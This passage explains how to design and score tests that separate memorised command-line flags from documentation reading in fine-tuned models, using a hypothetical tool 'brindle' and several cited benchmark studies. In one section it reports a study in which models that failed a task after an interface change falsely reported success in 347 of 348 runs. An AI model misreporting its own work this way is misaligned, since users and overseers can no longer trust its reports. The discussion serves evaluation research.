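A random split of the training data tests little more than new values, which both policies handle. The combination in the table doesn't distinguish them either, because applying the rules one flag at a time still gives the right command. A test that separates the policies needs flags that interact. For "Wait 10 seconds, then serve docs for 60 seconds", the rules give `--delay 10 --limit 60`. That would keep the site up for only 50 seconds, because `--limit` counts from the moment the user enters the command. The documentation reader writes `--delay 10 --limit 70`.

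Small design choices can also make a test useless. Both policies would pass if `brindle` accepted both `--port 8123` and `--port=8123`, as many real programs do, or if `tansy` also used `--port`. The error-message test catches a model that ignores feedback, but a model could pass it by learning one more rule, to use whatever flag the message names.

Memorised commands should help a model when the documentation is removed, whereas they hurt it when a flag is renamed. A high score without documentation shows that the model stored the commands during training, but it may still use documentation when it has some, so the tester has to combine this result with the others. A model that succeeds without documentation but keeps writing `--port` after the renaming relies on memory. A model that succeeds on both tests has memorised the old interface and can also read the new one.

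Renaming must be consistent. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) distinguishes giving each name a single replacement everywhere, which leaves the program the same, from drawing a separate replacement at each occurrence, which destroys the links between occurrences of the same name. For `brindle`, the new name must appear in the documentation, usage examples, error messages and the program itself. Otherwise the task may have no correct answer.

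Random and swapped names test different things, because a random string removes a helpful cue while a swapped name points to the wrong answer. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) treats neutral placeholders and misleading names as separate conditions, with the placeholders as a reference point between informative and misleading names.

If the new documentation swaps the meanings of `--delay` and `--limit`, it contradicts ordinary English as well as the model's training, and a sensible person might take it for a misprint. The tester can avoid this by fine-tuning the model on flags with arbitrary names, such as `-k` for the delay and `-m` for the limit, so that swapping them contradicts only what the model learned in fine-tuning.

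For the prediction test, the tester could ask the model to act as a terminal simulator and give the complete output of a command, a prompt pattern taken from *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026). A model fine-tuned to write only commands may do badly at this because it has become less likely to write anything else. Multiple-choice answers would reduce that risk.

### Controls

The untrained model should take every test with the same documentation, since odd names can make a task harder for any model. Both models' prompts should include a few examples of the output format from an unrelated tool, so that the untrained model doesn't fail just because it answers in full sentences.

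The tester also has to confirm that each altered task has an answer, by writing a new reference command, running it, and having someone solve a sample of the tasks from the documentation alone. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) includes a similar check on its hardest tests, in which part of a tool's reply was missing. Seven released models passed only 14.2% of these tests. An annotator could recover at least part of the answer in 41 of 60 sampled cases, but in only 7 of 20 at the most severe setting, so some of the failures are weak evidence about the models' abilities.

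Tests should score a command by what it does. *NeurIPS 2020 NLC2CMD Competition* (2021), a report on a contest in translating English into shell commands, gives three commands, built on `tree`, `ls` and `find`, that each list every file under a folder. A text comparison with any one of them would reject the other two. The report recommends running commands in a sandbox, but warns that side effects are hard to compare.

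The tester has to prepare the sandbox for each task. *Execution-Based Evaluation of Natural Language to Bash and PowerShell for Incident Remediation* (2024) describes creating a dummy user before testing a command that deletes one, then inspecting the system afterwards. One model's `exit` command ended the session before the inspection could run, so the developers ran each command in its own session. For `brindle`, a check that the site responds after 30 seconds would also pass a command with no time limit, so the tester needs to check again after the site should have stopped.

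*LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation* (2025) gives another model both commands and their outputs and asks whether the second command accomplishes the task. This method can allow for harmless differences in output, but it adds the judging model's mistakes to the score.

A test that checks only for the current name would be too lenient. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) tested whether models could write code for programming interfaces that had changed. When given documentation, the models adopted the change in 92.87% of cases, but only 66.36% of their programs ran.

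A checker that requires exact names can also be too strict. In *ALIAS*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) gave random names to the identifiers in 111 tasks written in TLA+, a formal language for describing how a system behaves over time. Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy fell from 28% to 18%, and GPT-5's from 9% to 7%. But the checker looked up constants and properties by exact name, and the descriptions of 78 tasks left out at least one name the checker required. A model might guess the conventional name `TypeOK`, but never its random replacement, `Octvcq`. When the researchers compared the behaviour of the specifications instead, the drop shrank to about 3 points for Opus and to zero for GPT-5.

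Running each test with and without constrained decoding helps separate errors of syntax from errors of choice. The grammar has to match the altered interface and allow all of its flags, since a grammar that allowed only one would reveal the answer. Suppose a model gets 50% of the random-name tasks right when it generates freely and 80% with the grammar. In about 30% of the tasks, the main problem was a flag that doesn't exist, and the free output will show whether the model wrote the old `--port` or misspelled `--zk4q`. In the remaining 20%, the model chose wrongly even though it could write only valid names. The 80% may overstate the model's understanding, because blocking `--port` can lead it to the right flag by elimination. When flags are swapped, both names remain valid, so the grammar makes no difference and a wrong flag is always an error of choice.

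### An invented example with 200 tasks

In this example with invented numbers, a tester writes 200 requests for `brindle` and runs each one twice, once with the original flag names and once with the flags renamed. The fine-tuned model falls from 184 correct to 102, and the model without fine-tuning falls from 80 to 72. Because both runs use the same requests, the tester can also count how many went from correct to incorrect and how many did the reverse.

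| | Trained model | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Right with both sets of names | 96 | 60 |
| Lost (right before, wrong after) | 88 | 20 |
| Gained (wrong before, right after) | 6 | 12 |
| Wrong with both | 10 | 108 |
| Total right, original names | 184 | 80 |
| Total right, new names | 102 | 72 |

The trained model solves 82 fewer of the 200 tasks, a drop of 41 percentage points, and the untrained model solves 8 fewer, a drop of 4 points. The trained model's drop is 37 points larger.

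McNemar's test estimates whether chance could explain each model's drop. It uses only the tasks that changed. If renaming had no effect on a model's overall chance of success, losses and gains would be about equally common, and this statistic would usually be small:

```
(lost - gained)² / (lost + gained)

trained:     (88 - 6)²  / 94 = 71.5
untrained:   (20 - 12)² / 32 =  2.0
```

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 less than 5% of the time. The value for the trained model's drop is far above 3.84, while the untrained model's drop could easily be due to chance.

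But the test doesn't compare the two drops, so getting only one significant result doesn't show that renaming affects only the trained model. The tester needs a margin of error for the 37-point difference between them. If the two models' changes are unrelated from task to task, the standard error of that difference is about 4.8 points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 28 to 46. A better method is to resample the 200 tasks many times, keeping all four results for each task together, and recalculate the difference each time.

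Renaming may not have made all 88 lost tasks harder. Zhang (2026) explains why in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, a review of what evaluations of tools and reusable skills measure. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task whatever the flags are called, two independent runs will show a loss a quarter of the time and a gain a quarter of the time. Even with three runs of each version, about 34% of such tasks would have fewer successes with the new names. One remedy is to run the original tasks twice and count how many results change. If the untrained model lost 16 tasks and gained 16 between identical runs, losing 20 and gaining 12 after the renaming would be unremarkable.

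A harder problem is that the models had unequal starting scores. The untrained model started at 40%, so failing every renamed task would have lowered its score by only 40 points, less than the trained model's drop of 41. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) divides each drop by the starting score for this reason. By that measure, the trained model lost 45% of its score and the untrained model lost 10%. The trained model's odds of success (successes divided by failures) fell by a factor of about 11, and the untrained model's by a factor of about 1.2.

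Here renaming hurt the trained model more by all three measures. When the measures conflict, as they did for Lv and colleagues' forbidden price tool, the tester should report all of them rather than choose one after seeing the results.

The tester can also compare the models only on tasks that both solved with the original names. This equalises the starting scores, but it also selects lucky successes, some of which would fail if the same test were run again. The untrained model probably has more of these lucky successes. The tester can reduce this bias by choosing the tasks from one set of runs and measuring the drop in score on another.

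Fine-tuning raised the score by 52 points with the original names (from 40% to 92%), but by only 15 points with the new names (from 36% to 51%). The difference is the same 37 points, so about 70% of the benefit depended on the old names. Because the other 15 points remained after the renaming, a developer who expected the flags to change would still prefer the trained model.

### What the extra drop can contain

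Comparing the fine-tuned model with the model before fine-tuning controls for the difficulty of unfamiliar names only if those names reduce both models' performance equally. Fine-tuning might have made the model worse at reading any unfamiliar name, even for tools it had never memorised.

Bisharat and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment suggests a better comparison. They trained two copies of a model on different halves of their tasks, so that each task was familiar to one copy and new to the other, and repeated this with a second model family. Even on tasks the copy had not seen, renaming lowered the score by 4.9 points for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and 1.3 points for Gemma 4 31B. Memorising those tasks in fine-tuning can't explain that part of the drop. Training had also made the reference answers more likely, and renaming removed about half of that increase in both families.

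The tester could give two copies of the model the same kind of training, one on the command-line tool `brindle` and the other on `tansy`, then test each copy on both tools before and after renaming their flags. If renaming each tool's flags lowered the score of the copy trained on it much more than the score of the other copy, memorised names would be the most likely cause.

The content of the wrong answers may be better evidence than their number. *When Names Disappear* (2025) reports that models sometimes gave memorised outputs for code even when the inputs had changed. Replacing familiar identifiers sharply reduced this, often to zero, which suggests that the names had served as cues for recalling the outputs. If the trained model's answers to 80 of its 88 lost `brindle` tasks contained the old name, `--port`, memory would be a good explanation. If most contained a misspelled `--listen`,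 the model had evidently read the new name but copied it incorrectly.

### Finding the first mistake

One early mistake can make a command wrong in several places. If a model writes `check` instead of `serve`, it may then leave out the port because `check` has no port flag. Scoring only the flags would record the missing port but not the wrong subcommand that led to it.

To find the source of such errors, *ToolRobustBench* divides a tool call into four steps: choosing a tool, understanding its schema, filling in the arguments and interpreting the result. A program checks each output in a fixed order, from whether the model wrote a call at all to whether the call worked, then traces the visible error to the earliest step that could have caused it. The table gives average success for the seven released models, which used 16 simulated tools.

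| What the researchers changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.979 |
| Tool names and descriptions | 0.918 |
| Wording of the request | 0.773 |
| Conditions during execution, such as timeouts | 0.688 |
| Content that the tool returned | 0.455 |

New names and descriptions lowered performance the least, and 89.1% of the failures they caused were wrong choices of tool. A test that stopped once the model had issued a correct call would have missed the two largest drops. This is a reason to test `brindle` with error messages and misleading outputs as well as renamed flags.

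The researchers also tried using the diagnosis to choose a repair. GPT-5.4 mini solved 21 of 30 tasks with altered interfaces, and all 30 once the prompt listed aliases next to the altered names. On 30 tasks with altered requests, the program had traced many failures to the choice of tool, although they looked like wrong arguments. As expected from the diagnosis, telling the model to reason step by step about the arguments left its score unchanged at 21 of 30.

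The labels partly depend on the designers' assumptions, because the program uses a list of expected failures for each kind of change to decide how far to trace an error back. Zheng and colleagues checked the labels and found that correcting the blamed step would have rescued the task in 71 of 98 cases. Most of the others had several independent faults or needed a later decision about an execution error. The benchmark covers only single calls, and because it doesn't involve fine-tuning, it can locate a failure but can't show that training caused it.

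### When the documentation is false

A different test changes the documentation but not the tool, so a model that reads the documentation carefully can do worse than one that doesn't read it at all. *AgentPerturb*, for example, altered long office tasks in twelve ways, four of which replaced true information with false information.

The researchers compared 67 edits to tool definitions for one model, Hunyuan-3-High. Rewriting a description was the smallest kind of edit but did the most damage, lowering success by 21.1 points. Adding a fake tool lowered it by 4.3 points and removing a real one by 5.3. According to one rewritten description, a tool for reading text files worked only with certain file types, although the tool itself hadn't changed. Xu, Han and colleagues point out that a false description produces no error message, so the model gets no sign that anything is wrong.

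The groups are small. The 21.1-point drop is a net loss of four tasks out of 19, compared with one task for each of the other kinds of edit. The researchers call the comparison descriptive because the groups also contained different tasks.

If anything, the result suggests that the model uses documentation, since a model that ignored the false description would have done no worse. In the `brindle` tests, the tester therefore has to change the program along with its documentation. Changing only the documentation can still be informative if the tester records the model's first command. If the documentation says `--listen` but the program still accepts only `--port`, the first command from a model that reads the documentation will fail, but it will contain `--listen`.

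### The harness affects the result

Even a well-built test measures a model in a particular harness. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) rewrote the code of real software projects without changing what it did, for instance by swapping the branches of a condition or inserting code that never runs. To check the rewrites, they applied each kind throughout three projects and ran about 43,000 tests, none of which changed its result. They had four models fix bugs in the original and rewritten projects, using two harnesses.

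On SWE-bench Verified, the four models ranked differently by points lost depending on the harness. Qwen 3.6-27B had the smallest drop in mini-SWE-agent (0.2 points) but the largest in OpenCode (5.5 points). MiniMax M2.5 lost more in mini-SWE-agent (2.7 points) than in OpenCode (0.5 points).

The exact rankings are uncertain, because the researchers could distinguish the drop from zero in only 6 of the 16 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. They ran each task 20 times in its original form and 20 times with different rewrites, but the result on a single task still had to change by about 25 points to be distinguishable from chance. The study changed the code that the agents worked on and left their tools alone, but the same caution applies to `brindle`. The harness has to stay the same while the flags change, and a claim about the model in general needs a second harness.

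Success rates did not measure the whole effect of the rewrites. On SWE-bench Verified, successful runs cost 4.0% to 22.9% more in every combination of model and harness. A model could similarly solve all the renamed `brindle` tasks but need three attempts at each, so the tester should count attempts as well as successes.

### Comparing runs that used the documentation

Suppose the documentation isn't in the prompt, but the model can get it by running `brindle --help`. Comparing runs in which it did so with runs in which it didn't is not a reliable way to measure the value of reading the documentation, because the model controls when it runs the command. If it does so mostly on hard tasks, reading the documentation can appear to lower the success rate even when it helps.

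Pairing each of these runs with a run of the same task without help doesn't fully solve the problem. A counterexample from Zhang is easy to adapt to `brindle`. Suppose the model succeeds half the time with or without help, but asks for help only in runs that are going to succeed. All the runs with help succeed, while the independent runs without it succeed half the time, so the comparison shows a 50-point benefit that doesn't exist.

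The tester can avoid this by deciding at random whether help is available and comparing all the runs, including those in which the model never asked for it. This measures the effect of making help available. To measure the effect of reading it, the tester has to wait until the model asks, then give the help text in some runs and withhold it in others.

Zhang examined 35 studies in detail, chosen for relevance rather than as a representative sample. None reported the share of tasks on which a tool or skill lowered the expected success rate. Zhang names two that reported gains and losses from paired runs, which are easy to mistake for that share.

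### Habit or inability

A model that fails when two flags swap meanings isn't using the new documentation correctly in that situation, but this doesn't show that it can't. A strong habit may prevent it from using an ability it still has.

In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found this pattern without any fine-tuning. They built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in versions that differed in one detail. For example, the calendar's field for participants was `attendees` in one version and `guests` in the other. In the task list, priority 1 could be the highest or the lowest, which is much like swapping the meanings of two flags. Six models did a task with one version and then, in the same conversation, a similar task with the other, without being told of the change. In comparison runs, the models did only the second task. The models could always search the current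 documentation.

When the documentation was complete, models that had not first done a task with the old version succeeded with the new one in 88% to 100% of runs, depending on the kind of change. Models that had done such a task succeeded in 26% to 49%. Both groups had the same parameters, so the models had the ability to use the new version, but one success with the old version was often enough to keep them from using it. Models that had done the earlier task searched the documentation before first trying to write data in at most 6% of runs.

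Some models failed even when the tool definition in the prompt listed the current fields. With that definition, success after an outdated task was 49%. The services accepted outdated calls without an error, and in 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the model reported that it had done the task.

Starting a new conversation would remove this habit because it came from the conversation, but a habit from fine-tuning would persist because it is in the model's parameters. To look for hidden ability in a fine-tuned model, the tester can return to the swapped-flag tasks the model failed and ask it what each flag does according to the documentation. If the model explains that `--delay 60` now stops the site after 60 seconds, but writes `--limit 60` when asked for a command, it can read the new meaning but doesn't apply it.

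The tester can also add a reminder to read the documentation. In *Experience Rot*, such a reminder helped only when it was next to the request and the documentation contained the answer. Just announcing an update barely helped. If a reminder brings the trained `brindle` model up to the untrained model's score or higher, habit is a better explanation than missing ability. If it doesn't, the ability may be missing, or the habit may be too strong for a reminder to correct.

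The user gets the wrong command whether the model has a bad habit or lacks an ability, so the distinction matters more to the developer. A different prompt or a little varied training might fix a habit, but a missing ability would probably take more than that to fix.

### Passing through practice

Passing a test is also ambiguous, because the model may have been trained on the same kind of change. Lv and colleagues' SFT model became much more robust after training on altered tools, but each kind of alteration helped most on tests that resembled it. Developers usually keep a released model's training data secret, so a tester can't rule out that the data included thousands of renamed tools.

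Practice with renaming could teach a model to read documentation, or it could teach a more flexible shortcut: find the line containing the word "port" and copy the flag at the start of it. A model using this shortcut would pass the `--listen` test, the random-name test and probably the `tansy` test while using almost none of the documentation's content.

The tester can defeat it by describing `--listen` without the word "port", or by adding a second flag whose description also mentions ports:

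```
  --listen N           accept visitors at this number
  --mirror N           also send a copy of each request to port N
```

For "Serve docs on port 8123", word matching now gives `--mirror 8123`, which leaves the site on port 4600. A model that compares the two descriptions writes `--listen 8123`. The task where `--limit` must include the delay is even harder for a matching rule, because the correct number, 70, is in neither the request nor the documentation.

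The developer should also keep whole kinds of change out of training. If the training data include renamed flags, swapped meanings and interacting flags make a stronger test than another set of new names. Writing some of the altered documentation after training has finished also helps, because nobody can then adjust the training data to match it.
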